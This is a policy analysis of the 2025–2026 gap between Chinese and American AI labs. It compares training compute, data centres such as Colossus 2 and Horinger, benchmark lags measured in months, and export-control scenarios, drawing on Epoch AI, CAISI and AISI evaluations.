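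Grok 4 makes the American lead in training compute look bigger than it is among the best models. Epoch AI suspects in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. The gap between R1 and o1 was only about tenfold, though Epoch AI's figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the training compute of their current models, so the table can't include them. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically.

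The size of the run also determines how much a very large data centre helps. At 30% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could do all the arithmetic for Grok 4 in about nine days. Horinger would take four months based on its H100e figure, but closer to eight in practice, because its chips would have to train with 16-bit numbers, which halves their speed. It could, however, repeat the pre-training of V4 Pro in about five days.

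A Chinese lab with access to a site like Horinger would therefore be short of compute mainly for work other than the final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, so it could test far more ideas before choosing which to scale up.

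### Electricity, building speed and engineers

China's clearest advantage is electricity, which can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, matching Colossus 2 would take about 2.3 gigawatts instead of 0.95. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost roughly $1.1 billion a year, a small sum next to the cost of the chips, and China's grid could probably supply it. SpaceX, by contrast, had to install gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly. But matching Colossus 2 would also take more than 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei will have built only about a million by the end of 2026.

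China's reputation for building quickly is harder to confirm at these sites. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that American data centres take about three years to build, while China can put up a hospital in a weekend. But Colossus 2 had its first 278,000 H100e running less than eight months after workers began clearing land next to an existing building. Horinger took 20 months to reach 19,000 H100e, and the VNET campus took 15 months to open its first building.

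One building at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but didn't come into use until May 2026. Part of the delay may have come from Huawei waiting for Ascend chips, though the images can't confirm this. If so, China may well build data center shells faster than the United States does without getting computing capacity any sooner.

China has also tried to connect its scattered data centres. A state research network that opened in December 2025 links 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of fibre, and its operators claim 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl, which relays the claim, sells data-centre services and has an interest in such projects. The network would let a lab combine chips at different sites, which could help a country with many half-empty data centres, but it wouldn't increase the number of chips in the country.

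Engineers are cheaper in China. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000–200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab with a thousand researchers might save $200 million a year, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in about two days. Researchers' skill matters more than their lower wages. DeepSeek's designs have cut the cost of training and serving models, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can copy them too. Epoch AI argues that a new method narrows a tenfold gap in compute only if it helps the lab with less compute more than the lab with more, and that American labs probably find new methods at least as fast because they have the compute to run more experiments. American labs also hire from the same pool of researchers, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

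## What the shortage does to model capability

American labs have several times as much compute as the best-supplied Chinese labs and probably more than ten times as much as Chinese start-ups. By most measurements from spring and summer 2026, the best Chinese models matched American ones released four to eight months earlier. The shortage probably explains much of that lag, but it is much shorter than the gap in compute alone would suggest, and it shrank during 2026 even though American labs were adding compute faster than Chinese ones.

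### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models are seven months behind on average. For 2026 it has published a different comparison, between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. This is a rough guide to the Chinese lag, since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese.

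In April, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking skills, found that the lag of open models had shrunk from the 6–10 months seen through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

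The index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, shows the shortest lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fable 5 came out in June, so American companies had passed K3's level only about a month earlier.

| Measurement | Models | Months behind |
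|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| British AISI, hacking | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 1 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, found that the model trailed the strongest American models in cyber capabilities. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 did not write an exploit that gave it full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step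 11 of the simulated attack. Some people concluded from K3 that the gap had closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew the same conclusion in its headline.

The measurements of particular models date from July or earlier, and the news since then is mixed. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), a state media report, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, after the new American rule on renting compute, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. MiniMax's M4 came out after both articles.

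### How to compute a lag in months

The usual method takes the release date of a Chinese model and looks for the first American model that scored at least as high:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − release date of the first American model to match it

The estimated lag between Chinese and American models depends heavily on which dates are used. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of 25 July 2025 scores 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first American model to reach that level was OpenAI's o3, which scores 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the lag is about seven months from the announcement or three from the release. The lag then grew, because no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data clearly beat Qwen3 in the rest of 2025. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3. Epoch AI found that the frontier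 has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that can be used to convert points into months.

| Way of measuring the lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Release of o3 to release of Qwen3 | 3 |
| Announcement of o3 to release of Qwen3 | 7 |
| Release of o3 to the end of 2025 | 8½ |
| Gap of 8.7 points at 14 points a year | 7½ |

All four figures describe the same models. Each ECI score is also uncertain by about three points either way, or nearly three months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between published lags means little.

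In Epoch AI's figures for 2026, the best open models trailed the leading closed models by four months on average and by eight points. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be about seven months. Both figures can be right if the closed models gained points faster than usual this year or in a few large jumps.

CAISI puts models and tasks on one scale, using a method from exam design called item response theory. Its software estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from the record of which models solved what:

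odds of solving a task = 10^((model's ability − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. CAISI can use this scale to compare models that took different sets of tests, but its estimates are less precise when there are few tests. It had only one benchmark, of 41 tasks, for K3's hacking ability, so the margin of error was wide.

Some sources give the gap as a percentage instead. The Stanford AI Index put it at 2.7% in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). These percentages depend on how the scale is set, and they shrink as tests become too easy. For example, the 8.7-point ECI gap is about 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's score only because Epoch AI chose to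 set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### What distorts the figures

Public benchmarks probably overstate the capability of Chinese models. Benchmark questions and answers can end up in training data, and a lab can tune a model to do well on them. CAISI's private benchmark, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores with GPT-5.5's. The last column treats each score as a success rate and shows how much higher GPT-5.5's odds of success are.

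| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, programming) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, programming) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| FrontierScience (public, science) | 74.5% | 79.0% | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| CTF-Archive (public, hacking) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 3.7 |
| ExploitBench (public, hacking) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 2.5 |

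GLM-5.2 is close to GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and far behind on the private one. But the gap is also large on both hacking benchmarks, which are public, so keeping a test private can't fully explain the gap. Chinese models may be weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks. Clark notes that the British institute also found a somewhat longer lag on long hacking tasks than on short ones.

Developers' own tests make their models look even better. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI is not neutral either, since it belongs to the department that runs the export controls, but it seems to have been careful.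 It used Zhipu's recommended settings, reproduced two of Zhipu's published results, and adopted a Zhipu prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%.

Open releases distort estimates of the lag in both directions. Chinese labs tend to publish a model soon after finishing it, while American labs often spend months testing theirs, so release dates make the Chinese labs look closer than they are. But comparisons of open models leave out the best models of Chinese companies that keep them closed, which can make the lag look larger. More companies may do this in future. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

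Unreleased American models hide part of the gap. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from spring 2026, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, beat Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, by 54 to 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. That suggests a lag of two months. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, and the writer thinks the true gap was about six months. Similarly, if Mythos was already better than K3, K3's lag was at least five months rather than one. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but they have much less reason to hold back a model that would bring in customers.

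Four to eight months is therefore a better estimate of the lag than one month, and the lag behind American labs' best internal models may be longer.

### From less compute to weaker models

The shortage affects capability partly by limiting the size of training runs. This effect has the most data behind it, since Epoch AI has estimated training compute for both Chinese and American models. More compute generally makes a better model, and American labs have used more. The size of the effect is hard to determine, as the comparison of models in the next section shows.

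Experiments take more of MiniMax's and Zhipu's compute than final training runs do, so a lab short of chips should run fewer experiments, discover fewer new methods and adopt more of other people's. The history of reasoning models fits this. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. But DeepSeek has also invented methods that other labs copied, and nobody has measured how many good ideas a lab loses for lack of chips, so I consider this effect plausible but unproven.

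Models learn long tasks mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they make repeated attempts. A lab with few chips, or with chips that have too little memory, can run fewer attempts. This would produce the weakness at long hacking tasks seen in GLM-5.2 and K3, but distillation could produce it too.

A lack of suitable compute has delayed at least one important model. DeepSeek's R2 missed its planned date in 2025 mainly because training on Huawei's chips failed. The evidence for more recent delays is weaker. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and DeepSeek's models to the new American rule and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation. But the article appeared on 26 November, only a week after the rule took effect, and data centres already serving Chinese customers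 have until February to get a licence. The rule can hardly have slowed a training run so soon, unless an operator cut off its customers early. If these models are late, the blocks on distillation or older problems are likelier causes.

**Less safety testing.** Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that labs short of compute are more likely to cut corners on safety. They have an interest in saying so, because the claim favours looser export controls, and the compute that testing needs doesn't support it very well. The British and American institutes gave K3 ten attempts at their simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens for each. The total is at most a billion tokens, about as many as Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash processed every eight seconds during its anonymous trial. K3 is a larger model, but it could still process that many in a few minutes on the same number of chips. Graylin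 and colleagues also report that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which explains thin testing better than a lack of chips does.

### Why a tenfold gap in compute becomes a lag of months

If capability depended only on training compute, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would have to wait until it could afford what the rival used earlier:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

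McGuire estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be 19 months behind. Training methods also improve, and Moonshot estimates that K3 turns compute into quality 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier. If every lab improves at that rate, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year and a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 12 months. The observed lag is four to eight months, which corresponds to a gap of only two- to fivefold. Chinese labs are therefore doing better than this simple model would predict for a tenfold gap.

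One is that extra compute brings less and less. Epoch AI's data allow a rough test.

| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Qwen3 reasoning model | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶, speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
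| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 150.0 |

Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute as R1 and scored about the same. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much as Qwen3 and scored two points higher, which is less than two months of progress. xAI seems to have used its compute badly, so these comparisons may overstate how steeply returns diminish. GPT-5 used 14 times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored nearly five points higher, or four months of progress. It scored more than ten points higher than gpt-oss-120b, which used the same compute as Qwen3. The gap between Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b is therefore larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3, so design, data and post-training matter at least as much as a tenfold difference in compute.

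Another explanation is that efficient designs and distillation make up much of the difference. If so, Chinese models should do well on familiar tasks, do worse on new ones, and rarely take the lead, because a lab can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. The PortBench results fit this pattern, as does the fact that no Chinese model has led ECI. The Decoder thinks K3's poor hacking results support the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. American companies block their public models from writing many exploits, so rivals would presumably have less to copy. But a lab that had done little reinforcement learning on hacking would get the same results. If distillation matters a lot, the lag should grow during 2027 as American labs get better at blocking it, even for a Chinese lab with plenty of chips.

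The third possibility is that the shortage's effect is delayed. Chinese labs bought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips before the rules tightened, and until November they could rent the newest ones abroad. A model also reflects the compute its developer had several months before its release. If so, the lag should widen from 2027 as old chips wear out and rented ones become harder to get. The lag has narrowed so far, which is not evidence against a delay, but nobody has yet seen the predicted widening.

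The compute advantage could also affect how widely AI is used. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast in spring 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and argued that the real American advantage lay in total compute, which determines how many people and companies can use AI. Chinese models were still more than half a year behind in December, so the forecast was somewhat too optimistic. The argument has held up better, since Zhipu and Moonshot had to turn away customers for models that were among the best in the world.

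Brookings attributes the shortage to a lack of capital as well as export controls. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, far more than their Chinese rivals. Without the controls, Chinese labs would have many more chips but still far fewer than American labs.

### Which Chinese labs lead

The lead in model capability inside China has moved between start-ups. Ranking labs by compute would put ByteDance first, and ranking them by closeness to the state would put Zhipu or a public institute first, so neither factor appears to decide which lab has the best models.

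| Released | Leading Chinese model | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mostly rented compute, few state ties |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Own clusters, no state shareholder yet |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Tens of thousands of Chinese chips, strong state ties |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Mostly rented compute, few state ties |

The ranking of the first three comes from CAISI's evaluations. K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in the hacking tests and, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, on many benchmarks. Moonshot, which owns little compute, led twice. The best-connected lab led once, for a month, and no public institute led.

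This is very little evidence. If eight labs had an equal chance of taking the lead each time, any one of them would miss out all four times with a probability of (7/8)⁴, or 59%, so ByteDance's absence could easily be chance. With eight labs, a correlation between compute and model scores would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and outsiders don't know how much compute most of the eight have. At the end of 2025, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also within 0.7 points of each other on ECI, which is less than three weeks of progress and far inside the margin of error.

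The comparison also favours labs that publish their models. CAISI downloads open models and runs them on its own servers, so a company that keeps its best model closed, as ByteDance usually has, is less likely to appear. ByteDance may also be using its chips for other things, such as running its chatbot and TikTok's recommendations. The record does show that a Chinese lab can reach the domestic frontier without its own large stock of chips or the state's backing.

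### Whether the controls work

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that controls widen the gap over time. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving computing power as the only American advantage. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027 if both companies follow their roadmaps. He expects the shortage to worsen every year because Chinese chip output grows roughly linearly while demand for compute grows exponentially. He notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint.

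By the same reasoning, he argued that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would have let each company build a site three times as powerful as the largest in the world at the time.

Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, calls scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese labs have adapted with offshore training, larger supernodes and more efficient models. He argues that successful workarounds become permanent while export controls can still be revised, so each further tightening achieves less and does more damage to trust and to American companies' sales. He accepts that the controls do real damage and that labs haven't fully got around them at the frontier.

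Advocates of controls told Graylin's group of critics, in effect, that the policy was meant to cause both the two-generation lag in chips and the extra work of adapting software. They also cite congressional projections that China won't have its own equivalent of the H200 until 2028, which suggests the controls are delaying China. Graylin's side can reply that McGuire forecast progress in chips, not in models. In the seven months after his article, the gap in chips developed much as he expected, but the gap in models shrank. Looser policy on the H200 can't explain the smaller gap in models, because few of those chips had reached Chinese labs. Chips rented abroad could explain it, and McGuire's supporters can fairly say that controls that leave this loophole open haven't had a proper test.

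Graylin's argument is strongest for software and model designs, which labs will keep whatever the US government does. It is weakest for offshore training, because he reports that frontier training still depends on Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad. The American rule put access to those chips at risk four months after his trip to Shanghai.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how much policy could change the compute gap, which it defines as American installed compute divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, Chinese firms may rent compute through American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The months in brackets are calculated with the formula above, at 10.5-fold growth a year.

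| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (10 months) | 5 times (8 months) | 3 times (6 months) |
| Strict | 12 times (13 months) | 17 times (14 months) | 5 times (8 months) |

The formula has overstated the lag so far, so the differences between cells are more useful than the absolute number of months. In 2027, strict enforcement adds about three months to the lag. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner. If strict controls did turn weak Chinese production into strong production, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as with looser controls and weak production. Even then, strict controls would leave the United States no worse off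 in 2030 on this measure, and further ahead in the years before.

Whether a three-month lead justifies the controls depends on how AI changes AI research. Some supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, expect models to do much of the work of building their successors soon. A small lead could then grow quickly, and American labs could risk slowing down for safety only if Chinese labs were slowing too. Huang's side expects gradual progress, in which a rival three months behind is an ordinary competitor. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute decides the race, but it projects that China will be only three to six months behind through 2028, about the same gap as in the summer of 2026.
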